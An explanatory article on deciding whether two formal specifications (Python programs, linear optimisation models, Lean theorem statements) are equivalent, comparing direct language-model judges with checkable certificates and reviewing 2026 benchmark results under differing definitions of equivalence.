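# Judging whether two formal specifications are equivalent: language-model verdicts and checked certificates

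## The task and the two ways of doing it

Equivalence checking is the task of deciding whether two formal specifications mean the same thing. A formal specification is a description in a language with exact meaning, such as a computer program, an optimisation model, or a statement in a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematics step by step. Two specifications can be equivalent even if they share almost no text, while a one-character difference can change the meaning. Engineers have long had special tools for checking equivalence. They can now also show both texts to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask whether they are equivalent.

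### Three kinds of formal specification

This Python program works out a delivery charge:

```
def fee(n):
    if n < 100: return 5
    return 0
```

The input `n` is the value of an order in whole dollars. Delivery costs $5 for orders under $100 and is free for all others. Python's rules determine the result for every `n`, so nobody has to guess what the author intended.

An optimisation model describes a choice that someone wants to make as well as possible within limits. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, use a workshop that makes x desks and y bookshelves. A desk earns $50 and a bookshelf $30, each takes one hour of machine time out of 100, and the market will absorb at most 70 bookshelves:

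```
maximise    50x + 30y
subject to  x + y ≤ 100,  y ≤ 70
            x ≥ 0,  y ≥ 0
```

Here x and y are the variables, the expression to maximise is the objective, and the inequalities are the constraints. A feasible point is a set of values that meets every constraint, such as 20 desks and 70 bookshelves, which gives a profit of $3,100. The optimum is the feasible point with the best objective value, which is 100 desks and no bookshelves, for a profit of $5,000. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a formulation, which leaves the data unspecified, from an instance, which has the numbers filled in. The workshop model above is an instance. Replacing 50, 30, 100 and 70 with letters makes it a formulation that covers every workshop of this kind.

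The last example is in Lean, a widely used proof assistant:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b)
```

The statement means that for all natural numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. The labels `ha` and `hb` name the two hypotheses, and the conclusion is on the last line. A proof would come after it. Without `(hb : Even b)`, the statement would still be valid Lean, but it would mean that an even number plus any natural number is even, which is false.

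### Who needs a verdict

Programmers need to judge whether two programs are equivalent whenever they change working code. *EQBENCH* (Badihi, Li and Rubin) lists software upgrades, optimisation and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) as the usual occasions. Language models now do much of this rewriting. Each rewrite carries an implicit claim that the new program behaves like the old one. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) points out that without an independent check, this claim is only as reliable as the model that produced the rewrite.

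In optimisation, people use language models to turn a problem described in words into a formulation, or to rewrite a working formulation so that it solves faster. Two correct formulations of the same problem can differ enormously in solving time. But a faster formulation is useful only if it still represents the right problem, so the user compares each new version with a reference formulation they already trust.

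Mathematicians have a similar need. Lean checks a proof against its formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the sentence in the textbook. A machine translation can therefore drop a hypothesis or change the range of a variable without causing an error in Lean. Models now translate whole books and papers, more than anyone can read. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, an automatic evaluator that compares each translation with a trusted one. Developers often use the evaluator's output as the reward when they train the next translation model. An evaluator that accepts unfaithful statements trains the new model to write them, and one that rejects valid rewordings limits how much the model improves.

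### Refuting is easier than confirming

Suppose someone rewrites the delivery program and slips:

```
def fee_typo(n):
    if n <= 100: return 5
    return 0
```

`fee` and `fee_typo` agree on every whole number except 100, where `fee` returns 0 and `fee_typo` returns 5. (Badihi and colleagues made edits of this sort, changing `<` to `<=`, to create non-equivalent pairs for testing tools.) The input 100 is a counterexample, a concrete input or point on which the two specifications differ. It proves that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check it by running both programs on 100, without knowing who found it or how.

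Agreement is much weaker evidence. A million inputs picked at random from the 4.3 billion that fit in a standard 32-bit integer would miss the number 100 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and every result would match. A tester who tries the boundary finds the fault at once, but has to read the code first to see where the boundary lies.

Now take a correct rewrite:

```
def fee_flipped(n):
    if n >= 100: return 0
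    return 5
```

Showing that `fee_flipped` matches `fee` on every whole number requires an argument, because no list of test results can cover infinitely many inputs. Every whole number is either below 100 or at least 100, and never both, so both programs return 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. This argument assumes that the inputs are whole numbers. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called "not a number", for which both comparisons are false. On that value, `fee` returns 0 and `fee_flipped` returns 5. Whether this difference matters depends on what the user means by "equivalent".

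The same is true of the workshop model. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal compare it with a copy that lacks the constraint y ≤ 70. Both have the same optimal solution, 100 desks for a profit of $5,000, because the missing constraint does not affect the optimum. But making 80 bookshelves and no desks is feasible only in the copy. If the profit on a bookshelf rose to $60, the optimal plans would also differ. The original would give 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, while the copy would give 100 bookshelves, more than the market will take.

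No procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Suppose there were one. Take any program and any input to it, and write a new program that runs the old one on that input and, if the run finishes, computes `fee(n)`. The new program is equivalent to `fee` exactly when the old one finishes on that input. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

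Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a far more general result, now known as Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can decide from a program's text whether the program has that property. Being equivalent to `fee` is one such property. A similar limit applies to Lean statements. A statement is equivalent to the trivial statement `True` exactly when it holds, so a perfect equivalence procedure would decide all of arithmetic, which is also impossible.

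Rice's theorem limits only general methods. "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", Rice added, and the argument about `fee_flipped` is a small example. For two linear optimisation models with all their numbers filled in, there is a procedure that always finishes, though it may be slow. But a method meant for all programs must sometimes give a wrong answer or be inconclusive, with neither evidence of equivalence nor a counterexample. This applies to language models too, since a model running on a computer is itself a procedure.

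### A verdict, or evidence that another program can check

A direct judge is a language model that reads two specifications and outputs a verdict on whether they are equivalent, with no outside check. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, uses a typical prompt in its evaluation. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert in formal mathematics, supplies a candidate Lean file and a trusted source, and asks whether the theorem statements express the same mathematical claims. It instructs the model to ignore whether the proofs are correct for this question. If the statements do not match, the candidate scores −1 regardless of its proofs.

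A direct judge needs no special software, can take any language the model has learned to read, and may spot a stray `<=` that a million random tests would miss. But a correct verdict can come from sound reasoning or from the fact that the two texts look alike, and the word "equivalent" doesn't show which. Asking the model to explain its verdict helps less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues observe that a correct argument and a nearly correct one look the same on the page, so a reader has to redo the proof to tell them apart.

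The alternative is to ask for a certificate, which is evidence for a verdict that a separate program, the verifier, can check without trusting whoever produced it. A certificate of non-equivalence can be a counterexample, and the verifier then only has to run both programs on it. A certificate of equivalence takes more work, and can be a full proof. For optimisation models it often starts from a correspondence, a rule that turns the variables or solutions of one specification into those of the other, and the verifier confirms that the rule works. A language model may still find the counterexample, correspondence or proof. Robbins and colleagues built both versions of the task around one definition of equivalence for optimisation formulations. In FLARE, a language model has to write a Lean proof that the definition holds, while in FLARE-NL it is given the definition and only has to give a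 verdict.

Certificates are much older than language models. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that software for complex tasks should supply a certificate with every output. They start with a puzzle about networks. Given some points and the lines between them, can one colour each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one? If the program answers only "yes" or "no", the user has to trust it. If a "yes" comes with a colouring, the user can check that each line's ends have different colours. For a "no", the program can supply a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, so the last point would have the same colour as the first, which it is joined to. The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every network without a valid colouring contains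 one.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Someone searching for a proof may try thousands of steps that lead nowhere, but the finished proof contains only the steps that worked, and a verifier just checks in order that the rules allow each one. The verifier can therefore be a small program, simple enough for people to examine carefully, no matter how large or unreliable the system that produces the certificates is.

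SMT solvers are one common kind of verifier. The letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories, which Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define as the problem of determining whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. "Satisfiable" means that some choice of values makes the formula true. To check equivalence, one writes a formula for the opposite of what one hopes to show, and has the solver look for values that satisfy it. For the delivery programs, the formula would describe a whole number on which they return different amounts. There are three possible results:

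| Result | Meaning for the claim of equivalence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | false, and the values found are a counterexample | `fee` and `fee_typo`, with n = 100 |
| unsatisfiable | true, since no counterexample exists | `fee` and `fee_flipped` on whole numbers |
| unknown | inconclusive | possible when the formulas involve harder arithmetic |

The user can check a "satisfiable" result by hand by substituting the solver's values into both specifications. To accept an "unsatisfiable" result, the user usually has to trust the solver and trust that the formula describes the two specifications correctly.

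Lean can handle claims that a solver cannot, but someone or something has to find the proof. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which, according to *The Lean Language Reference*, only checks proofs in one simple internal language. Users seldom write that language themselves. They write commands called tactics, which construct the internal proof. A faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic constructs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* likewise explains that users do not need to trust the programs that search for proofs, however complex those programs are. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean proofs. Users must still trust the kernel and other parts of the system, such as the computer's hardware and operating system.

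A failed attempt at a certificate proves very little. McConnell and colleagues note that when a checker rejects a certificate, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but the certificate faulty. Li and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, where a rejection means that no acceptable proof was found. The two statements may still be equivalent.

### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of error

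A method can err by judging a non-equivalent pair equivalent (a false equivalence) or an equivalent pair not equivalent (a missed equivalence). A method is sound if it never accepts a non-equivalent pair, and complete if it accepts every equivalent one.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, remarks that a bank can stop all card fraud by refusing every payment. Similarly, a method that never returns "equivalent" is perfectly sound but useless. Rice's theorem rules out having both properties for sufficiently interesting problems. If forced to choose, Meyer would generally keep soundness, since a missed fault does more damage than a false alarm. He adds that in practice people soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

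Meyer also warns that "unsound" and "incomplete" change places when a tool's purpose changes. Suppose a tool wrongly marks a piece of working code as unreachable. This mistake makes the tool unsound if a compiler deletes whatever it marks, but incomplete if the tool only advises programmers on style. Here, "accept" always means a verdict of "equivalent".

Because soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing, people who test imperfect methods use two percentages instead. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are truly equivalent, and recall is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the method accepts. Imagine 100 pairs, 60 of them equivalent, and a method that accepts 50, of which 48 are equivalent. Its precision is 48 out of 50, or 96 per cent, and its recall is 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent. The two wrong acceptances are false equivalences. Of the 12 equivalent pairs that the method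 did not accept, perhaps five got the verdict "not equivalent" and seven came out inconclusive. Only the five are missed equivalences, but all 12 pull recall down. (Meyer himself computes precision over the rejected cases, because he has in mind tools that hunt for faults, so it pays to look at which verdict a published figure counts.)

If the verifier is sound, a method that accepts only on a valid certificate has perfect precision for the exact claim the verifier checked. Its recall depends on how often the model, or other search procedure, finds a certificate. A direct judge has no guaranteed precision or recall, and both can be measured only by testing it on pairs whose answer is already known.

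## Deciding which kind of equivalence is meant

The capped model is the workshop model with its limit of 70 bookshelves, and the uncapped model is the copy without that limit. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal label pairs like this "not equivalent". Someone who solves both models and compares the results would call them equivalent, because both give $5,000. They are also equivalent under the relation that Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *RPX* for checking models rewritten by AI.

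The mathematics behind all three verdicts is correct. They differ because they use different definitions of equivalence, and a judge asked only "are these equivalent?" has to guess which one the user wants.

### Four relations between optimisation models

Comparing solutions requires a correspondence between the variables. In the workshop this is trivial, since x counts desks and y counts bookshelves in both models. Once the correspondence is fixed, four relations are in common use:

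- Two models have the same optimal value if the best achievable objective value is the same in both.
- They have the same feasible set if every point that one allows, the other allows too.
- They order solutions the same way if, for any two points a and b feasible in both, one model rates a at least as good as b exactly when the other does.
- Their optimal solutions match if a point is optimal in one exactly when it is optimal in the other. A model can have several optimal solutions, all equally good.

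The capped and uncapped models have the same optimal value and optimal plan but different feasible sets, because only the uncapped model allows (0, 100), which is 100 bookshelves and no desks. If the profit on a bookshelf were $60 instead of $30, the optimal values would differ too, at $5,700 with the cap and $6,000 without it. If it were $50, the same as for a desk, every plan that uses all 100 hours would earn $5,000. The optimal values would then be equal, but (0, 100) would be optimal only in the uncapped model.

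The uncapped model may still be useful at $60, because for some purposes a manager only needs an upper bound on earnings. *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019) distinguishes an exact reformulation, whose optimal solutions can easily be converted into optimal solutions of the original, from a relaxation, whose optimal value only gives a bound. The $6,000 figure is such a bound, since the real workshop cannot earn more than that.

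Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's supplier example goes wrong in the opposite way. A company needs at least 100 units of material. Supplier A charges $4 a unit and can deliver 60, and supplier B charges $6 and can deliver 70:

```
minimise    4x + 6y
subject to  x + y ≥ 100,  x ≤ 60,  y ≤ 70
            x ≥ 0,  y ≥ 0
```

The cheapest plan buys 60 units from A and 40 from B, for $480. A second model measures cost in cents, so its objective is 400x + 600y and its optimal value is 48,000. Anyone comparing 480 with 48,000 would judge the models not equivalent, although they allow the same purchases, rank them in the same order and have the same optimal plan.

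| Pair | Same optimal value | Same feasible set | Same ordering | Matching optimal solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, bookshelf at $30 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Workshop, bookshelf at $50 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Workshop, bookshelf at $60 | no | no | yes | no |
| Supplier, dollars and cents | no | yes | yes | yes |

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal require equivalent models to have the same feasible set and the same ordering of feasible points, and prove that such models have the same optimal solutions. If a point is optimal in model A, then A ranks it at least as high as every other feasible point. Model B has the same feasible points and ranks them the same way, so the point is optimal in B too. Two models can also have the same optimal solutions without meeting both requirements, as the first row of the table shows.

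Requiring two models to have the same feasible set also rules out useful rewrites. Bai and colleagues describe sending 0, 1 or 2 units through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. The original model decides on each link separately, while the rewrite either opens both, for 3, or opens neither. The original has six feasible combinations, including pointless ones such as opening the first link alone and sending nothing. The rewrite has only four, so the combinations can't be matched one to one. Yet both models have the same best plan, which is to open both links and send two units.

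Bai and colleagues therefore ask for less. Given any feasible plan in one model, there must be a rule that turns it into a feasible plan in the other that is at least as good, and this must work in both directions. In the workshop at $30, any uncapped plan can be converted by making desks in place of its bookshelves. When both models have an optimal solution, this relation holds exactly when their optimal values are equal. If the values are equal, every feasible solution of one model can be converted into an optimal solution of the other. If they differ, the model with the worse optimal value has no feasible solution as good as the other's optimum. Under this relation, the workshop pair at $30 is equivalent and the dollars and cents models are not, which reverses both of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's verdicts. An RPX certificate provides more than a comparison of optimal values because it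 spells out the conversions, which a checker can confirm without solving either model.

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-way relation. Every optimal solution of the new model must lead, by a reasonably fast calculation, to an optimal solution of the old one, but the new model may lose some optimal solutions. Suppose two identical vans share three parcels, and the two best plans are to give two parcels to either van and one to the other. Modellers often add a rule that van A carries at least as many parcels as van B, so that the solver does not search through mirror images of the same plan. This rule removes one of the two best plans. The relation still accepts the new model, although the optimal solutions no longer match in the sense defined above.

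Published error rates can include disagreements over what equivalence means. In one of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's comparisons, the prompt given to a Gemini model defined equivalence as identical feasible regions and objective contours, reachable by renaming, reordering or rearranging the constraints. The answer key also counted linear substitutions as equivalent, such as splitting x into x₁ + x₂. Gemini's verdict agreed with the key on 6 of 243 such pairs. We cannot tell from the totals how many of the other 237 verdicts came from misreading the optimization models and how many from following the prompt.

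### Reporting several relations at once

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) avoids choosing a single relation by reporting on seven questions, E0 to E6. Zhu and Xu gave language models optimisation problems in words and asked for a program that builds the corresponding optimisation model. A checking program with no language model in it then compared each candidate with a trusted reference on the seven questions. The test used 173 problems, each worded in two ways, so each language model made 346 attempts, with no repairs. The table gives the number of attempts for which the checker confirmed each property, followed by the number for which it refuted it. A dash means that the checker never refutes that property.

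| Entry | Question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Does the program run and produce a readable model? | 334 / 12 | 156 / 181 | 196 / 131 |
| E1 | Is there a checked correspondence between the variables? | 277 / – | 130 / – | 164 / – |
| E2 | Are the feasible sets the same? | 108 / 6 | 41 / 4 | 84 / 3 |
| E3 | Are they the same once extra variables are ignored? | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
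| E4 | Is the ordering the same? | 138 / 1 | 40 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| E5 | Is the optimal value the same? | 107 / 42 | 36 / 31 | 79 / 22 |
| E6 | Do the optimal solutions match? | 70 / – | 16 / – | 58 / – |

Zhu and Xu call this a profile and warn against reading it as a ladder. Passing E5 does not imply passing E2, as the workshop shows, and the supplier pair passes E2, E4 and E6 but fails E5. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, and one model minimises x while the other maximises it, the feasible sets are the same but the orderings are opposite. In another of their examples, x can only be 0 or 1, and one model minimises x while the other minimises 1 − x. Both have optimal value 0, the first at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The optimal solutions differ if x in the first model corresponds to x in the second, but match if it corresponds to 1 − x. A verdict about solutions therefore holds only under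 a stated correspondence.

The checker can also leave a question unsettled. E1 is never "false", because failing to find a correspondence doesn't prove that none exists. E2 is "false" only if the checker has a complete list of the correspondences it permits and, for each one, a point that is feasible in one model but not in the other. It can confirm that the list is complete only when a model has at most seven variables, none of them restricted to 0 or 1. Otherwise the result is "unknown". Separate labels cover running out of time (two minutes for each pair), models with unsupported features such as squared terms, questions that do not apply, and questions skipped because an earlier step failed. The checker settled E2 for only 114 of the 277 GPT-5.4 candidates with a correspondence.

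Among the candidates that ran, the checker refuted at least one relation for 49 from GPT-5.4, 35 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 from Qwen3.5. All 109 would have passed a test that checked only whether the code runs. They aren't necessarily all unusable, because in 95 cases the refuted relation was equality of optimal values, which changing the units from dollars to cents would also break. Thirteen candidates had a different feasible set and one had a different ordering. Many comparisons ended without an answer, so more than 109 candidates may well differ from the reference in some way.

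Zhu and Xu also tried a structural comparison, using their own version of ORGEval. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* describes the idea, which is to draw each model as a graph linking variables to constraints and test whether the two graphs are the same apart from the names. This comparison rejected 25, 8 and 18 candidates whose feasible sets the checker had proved equal to the reference, about a fifth of all such candidates. Adding x + y ≤ 150 to the workshop, for example, could cause such a rejection, because it puts an extra constraint in the graph without excluding any plan.

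Some of those 51 rejections may still be right, since models with equal feasible sets can have different objectives. At least one was wrong by every other standard in the profile. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a model with five yes-or-no variables. The checker went through all 32 combinations to confirm that the feasible sets were equal, and also confirmed that the ordering, the optimal value and the optimal solutions matched.

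### One instance or every instance

ModelEquivBench compares instances, which have all their numbers filled in. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's tool also fixes the size of each model before checking it, so its certificate covers only that size. A formulation is meant for data that nobody has seen yet. Two formulations agree on all instances if the chosen relation holds for every permitted set of data, given a rule that converts one formulation's data into the other's. For the supplier, the rule is to multiply each price by 100.

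Suppose a desk earns c and a bookshelf d, both positive, with H hours of machine time and demand for D bookshelves. The best uncapped value is H times the larger of c and d. The capped model reaches the same value if c ≥ d, and also if D ≥ H, because then there isn't enough machine time to exceed the demand. Otherwise its best value is dD + c(H − D), which is smaller. The two formulations therefore don't have the same optimal value on all instances, but adding the written assumption that a bookshelf never earns more than a desk makes them equivalent in this sense.

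Zhai and colleagues' test collection includes rewrites that replace a whole-number variable with its decimal digits, for example x = x₀ + 10x₁. Two digits can represent numbers only up to 99. This doesn't affect the best plan for a workshop with 90 hours of machine time, but with 100 hours the best plan is 100 desks, which the rewrite excludes. The collection labels such rewrites equivalent, which is correct under its definition because each has enough digits for the instance supplied with it. Robbins and colleagues require agreement on every instance, so when they reused some of these problems they changed the label to "invalid", which is correct under theirs.

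Robbins and colleagues also examined 43 extra constraints proposed by EvoCut, a system that uses a language model to find constraints that make a formulation faster to solve. EvoCut keeps a constraint if the optimal value stays the same on a small set of test instances. Five of the 43 exclude solutions that the original formulation allows. Three of the five concern the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. One forbids going round a triangle that includes the starting city. This is harmless with four or more cities, because such a triangle would leave a city out, but with three cities the triangle is the only possible tour. Robbins and colleagues concede that nobody needs a solver for three cities, and a note limiting the constraints to at least four cities would repair all three. The other two constraints belong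 to a puzzle about covering a square grid with rectangular tiles, and they change which solutions are optimal.

### The same question for programs

Wei, Cao and colleagues, in *EquiBench*, define program equivalence as identical outputs for all possible inputs. That is the natural relation, but it leaves some details open. These two Python functions both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
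def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    while n != 0:
        total = total + n
        n = n - 1
    return total

def formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Both functions return 10 for n = 4, and they agree whenever n is zero or more. For n = −1, `formula` returns 0 but `add_up` never finishes, because it counts down from −1 and never reaches zero. The functions are equivalent on all whole numbers if the relation is "the same output whenever both finish". They are not equivalent if a program that runs forever counts as different from one that stops. Restricting the input to n ≥ 0 makes them equivalent under either relation, and the programmer may have intended that restriction.

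The type of number matters as well. Python's whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows, but Java's ordinary whole-number type has 32 bits and wraps round from its largest value, 2,147,483,647, to its smallest. For n = 46,341, a Java version of `formula` returns −1,073,716,337 because the product n × (n + 1) is too large for the type. `add_up` never forms that product, so it returns the correct total, 1,073,767,311, which does fit. Unlike in Python, `add_up` also stops in Java when it starts from −1. It counts down to the smallest value, wraps round to the largest, and reaches zero after about 4.3 billion steps. It then returns −2,147,483,648, while `formula` returns 0.

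### What to write down before asking

Unstated assumptions cause problems for language models as well as people. When Robbins and colleagues listed every assumption in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 judged all the pairs in their test correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 96.3 per cent correctly. They then removed the assumptions that modellers usually leave unstated and let the models supply reasonable ones. Accuracy fell to 93.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 75.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a bigger drop than when the definition of equivalence was left out.

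*RobustOPT* (2026), a system for planning with uncertain data, keeps a record for each rewrite. It holds the original model, the rewritten one, the rule connecting their decisions, and the premises on the data under which the rewrite is exact. A request for a verdict, whether to a colleague or to a language model, needs much the same information:

1. What the answer is for. A budget may need only the optimal value, a purchase order needs an optimal plan, and someone who expects prices to change needs the same feasible set.
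2. The relation, in a sentence precise enough to test on an example, and whether it has to hold in both directions.
3. How the variables correspond, what to do with variables that appear in only one model, and whether the judge may look for a different correspondence.
4. Whether the objective may change its units.
5. Whether the claim covers one instance or all of them, and if all, how the data of one formulation become the data of the other.
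6. Every assumption about the data, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
7. What to conclude if neither model has a feasible solution. A diet plan and a train timetable with contradictory constraints have the same feasible set, namely the empty one.
8. For programs, the permitted inputs, the type of number, whether failing to finish counts as a difference, and whether "output" includes printed text, error messages and changed files.
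9. Whether the judge may answer "inconclusive", and what evidence should come with a "yes" or a "no".

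## Asking a model directly about two optimisation models

In 2026 two research teams asked language models directly whether pairs of optimisation models were equivalent. In Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's test, the language models missed more than half of the equivalent pairs, whereas Claude Opus 5 made no mistakes when Robbins and colleagues tested it.

### Judges that mostly answer "not equivalent"

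Bhattacharyya and Baranwal used 2,178 pairs from EquivaFormulation, a test collection built by Zhai and colleagues. Each pair consists of a small optimisation problem and an altered copy. Six of the nine kinds of alteration preserve the meaning. They asked one language model only for a yes or a no. They gave the other, a Gemini model, a definition of equivalence and told it to think step by step, matching up the variables, parameters, objectives and constraints before its verdict. The table gives the number of correct verdicts and shows what each alteration would do to the workshop model.

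| Alteration | In the workshop | Pairs | Bare prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables and data | d and b for x and y | 243 | 152 | 226 |
| Rescale the objective | profit in cents | 243 | 82 | 157 |
| Move the objective into a constraint | maximise z, where z = 50x + 30y | 243 | 84 | 110 |
| Add slack variables | x + y + s = 100, s ≥ 0 | 243 | 57 | 60 |
| Replace variables with digits | x = x₀ + 10x₁ | 234 | 56 | 79 |
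| Substitute variables linearly | x = x₁ + x₂ | 243 | 1 | 6 |
| **All equivalent pairs** | | **1,449** | **432** | **638** |
| Swap in an unrelated model | a diet plan | 243 | 239 | 238 |
| Swap in an unrelated model with nothing to optimise | any diet that meets the limits | 243 | 243 | 242 |
| Drop a constraint that does not affect the optimum | no y ≤ 70 | 243 | 243 | 240 |
| **All non-equivalent pairs** | | **729** | **725** | **720** |

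The bare judge identified 30 per cent of the equivalent pairs and Gemini 44 per cent. Nearly all their errors were missed equivalences. The bare judge missed 1,017 equivalent pairs and wrongly labelled four pairs equivalent, while Gemini missed 811 and wrongly labelled nine.

Both did worst on linear substitution. Suppose the workshop counts its morning and afternoon production separately:

```
maximise    50x₁ + 50x₂ + 30y₁ + 30y₂
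subject to  x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂ ≤ 100,  y₁ + y₂ ≤ 70
            x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ ≥ 0
```

Both models describe the same workshop. To see that, a judge has to find the correspondence x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then check that it fits the objective and every constraint. A judge that only tries to match variables one to one finds two in one model and four in the other, and may stop there. Every rewritten model differs from the original somewhere, so a judge can always cite a difference in support of "not equivalent". But a difference in the text isn't a counterexample. A counterexample would be a production plan that only one model allows, or two plans that the models rank differently, and neither exists here.

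The bare judge's rejection of 725 of 729 non-equivalent pairs is less impressive given that it answered "not equivalent" 1,742 times in 2,178, or 80 per cent of the time. A judge that always gave that answer would have rejected all 729. One of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's other baselines, a program that matches the declarations of the two models character by character, did reject all 729.

The non-equivalent pairs were also easy for a reader to judge. Two thirds of them pair the original with a model of a different problem. In the rest, the altered model lacks a constraint, which someone comparing optimal values can miss but someone reading the two texts would notice. None of the nine alterations combines a thorough rewrite with one small mistake, as in the morning and afternoon model with a demand limit of 80 instead of 70. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal wrote 50 such pairs, with nonlinear rewrites,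 but tested only their own tool on them.

How often each verdict was right matters more to someone using these judges. The bare judge's "equivalent" verdicts were right 432 times out of 436, but its "not equivalent" verdicts were wrong 1,017 times out of 1,742, or 58 per cent of the time. Gemini's "not equivalent" verdicts were also wrong more than half the time, at 53 per cent. These rates depend on the mix of pairs, and two thirds of the pairs in this collection were equivalent.

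The narrow definition of equivalence that Gemini was given accounts for part of the pattern. It expressly allowed renaming, and Gemini recognised 93 per cent of the renamed pairs. Rescaling the objective preserves the required "objective contours" but was not on the list of permitted changes, and Gemini recognised 65 per cent of those pairs. The other four alterations add or replace variables, which the list did not cover, and Gemini recognised 26 per cent of those. A model that follows its instructions closely would behave in much this way. But the definition can't be the whole explanation, because the bare judge, which was asked only for a yes or a no, had recognition rates that fell in the same order, at 63, 34 and 21 per cent.

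Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran a graph comparison, much like the one Zhu and Xu tried, that used no language model and did about as well as Gemini. It accepted 651 of the equivalent pairs and rejected 718 of the non-equivalent ones, compared with 638 and 720 for Gemini. Among the equivalent pairs, it recognised every renamed or rescaled pair but very few of the rest. Gemini also recognised mainly these two kinds, so its step-by-step analysis may have done little more than compare structure.

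We don't know how capable these judges were. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal say their own tool uses GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but they do not name the model given the bare prompt or the version of Gemini. The improvement from 432 to 638 may therefore be due as much to a different model as to the step-by-step instruction. The two judges averaged about one second and two seconds a pair.

### A prompt that leaves less to guess

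FLARE-NL, the direct judge that Robbins and colleagues built, gives the model more information about each formulation: a description of the problem in words, the data it needs, the assumptions about that data, the variables, and each constraint as both a sentence and a formula. The model also receives the rule that turns formulation A's data into formulation B's, with an instruction not to look for a different rule.

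The prompt then defines the relation. B is a reformulation of A if all of the following hold for every permitted set of data:

1. A forward rule turns each feasible solution of A into a feasible solution of B.
2. A backward rule, which must be reasonably fast to compute, turns each feasible solution of B into a feasible solution of A.
3. One function turns A's objective values into B's, and it gives the right value whichever rule made the conversion.
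4. That function is strictly increasing, so a higher value in A always becomes a higher value in B.

The morning and afternoon model meets these conditions. The forward rule assigns all production to the morning, the backward rule adds the morning and afternoon amounts, and profit stays the same. For a model in cents, both rules leave the plan unchanged and the function multiplies profit by 100. The definition therefore covers both linear substitution and rescaling.

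The definition doesn't require the two models to allow the same plans, though. In the workshop example, any plan that meets the limit of 70 bookshelves is also feasible without the limit, so the forward rule can leave the plan unchanged. In the other direction, surplus bookshelves can become desks at a rate of five to three, since five bookshelves and three desks both earn $150. The plan for 100 bookshelves becomes 70 bookshelves and 18 desks, which still earns $3,000 and uses less machine time. Taken literally, the definition makes the uncapped instance a reformulation of the capped one, but the pair is labelled "not equivalent" in Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's answer key.

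Robbins and colleagues apply their definition only to NP-hard problems, a large class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They would not apply it to a problem as easy as the workshop. If a problem is easy to solve, a backward rule could work out the answer from scratch without using the solution it receives. They therefore tested on only 54 of the 89 pairs in their collection, FormulationBench.

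The prompt ends with instructions to assume nothing about the data beyond what the descriptions state and, when uncertain, to answer that B is not a reformulation. The model then gives a short summary of its conclusion and a verdict of true or false. Robbins and colleagues also turned on reasoning, a mode in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

### No errors in 162 verdicts

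Of the 54 pairs, 42 are equivalent under the definition and 12 are not. Robbins and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about each pair three times, and all 162 verdicts were correct. Each verdict took 14 seconds and cost just under five cents on average. Comparing optimal values on one instance got 83 per cent of the same pairs right. But repeating the same pairs tests consistency more than breadth, and only the 12 non-equivalent pairs could have produced a false verdict of equivalence.

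Many of these pairs are harder than those in EquivaFormulation. In 28 of them, B is A plus an extra constraint that EvoCut proposed, so the judge has to decide whether the constraint excludes any solution. One such constraint, for the travelling-salesman problem, forbids going from one city to another and straight back. With three or more cities, this excludes only routes that are not complete tours, but with two cities it excludes the only tour. The description allows two or more cities, so the correct verdict is "not a reformulation", and a judge that relies on the usual assumptions about the problem would get it wrong.

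Another eight pairs each contain a fast and a slow formulation of a practical problem, such as locating hospitals in Timor-Leste. In five of the 54 pairs, the solutions correspond only through a nonlinear rule, and Claude Opus 5 also got those right.

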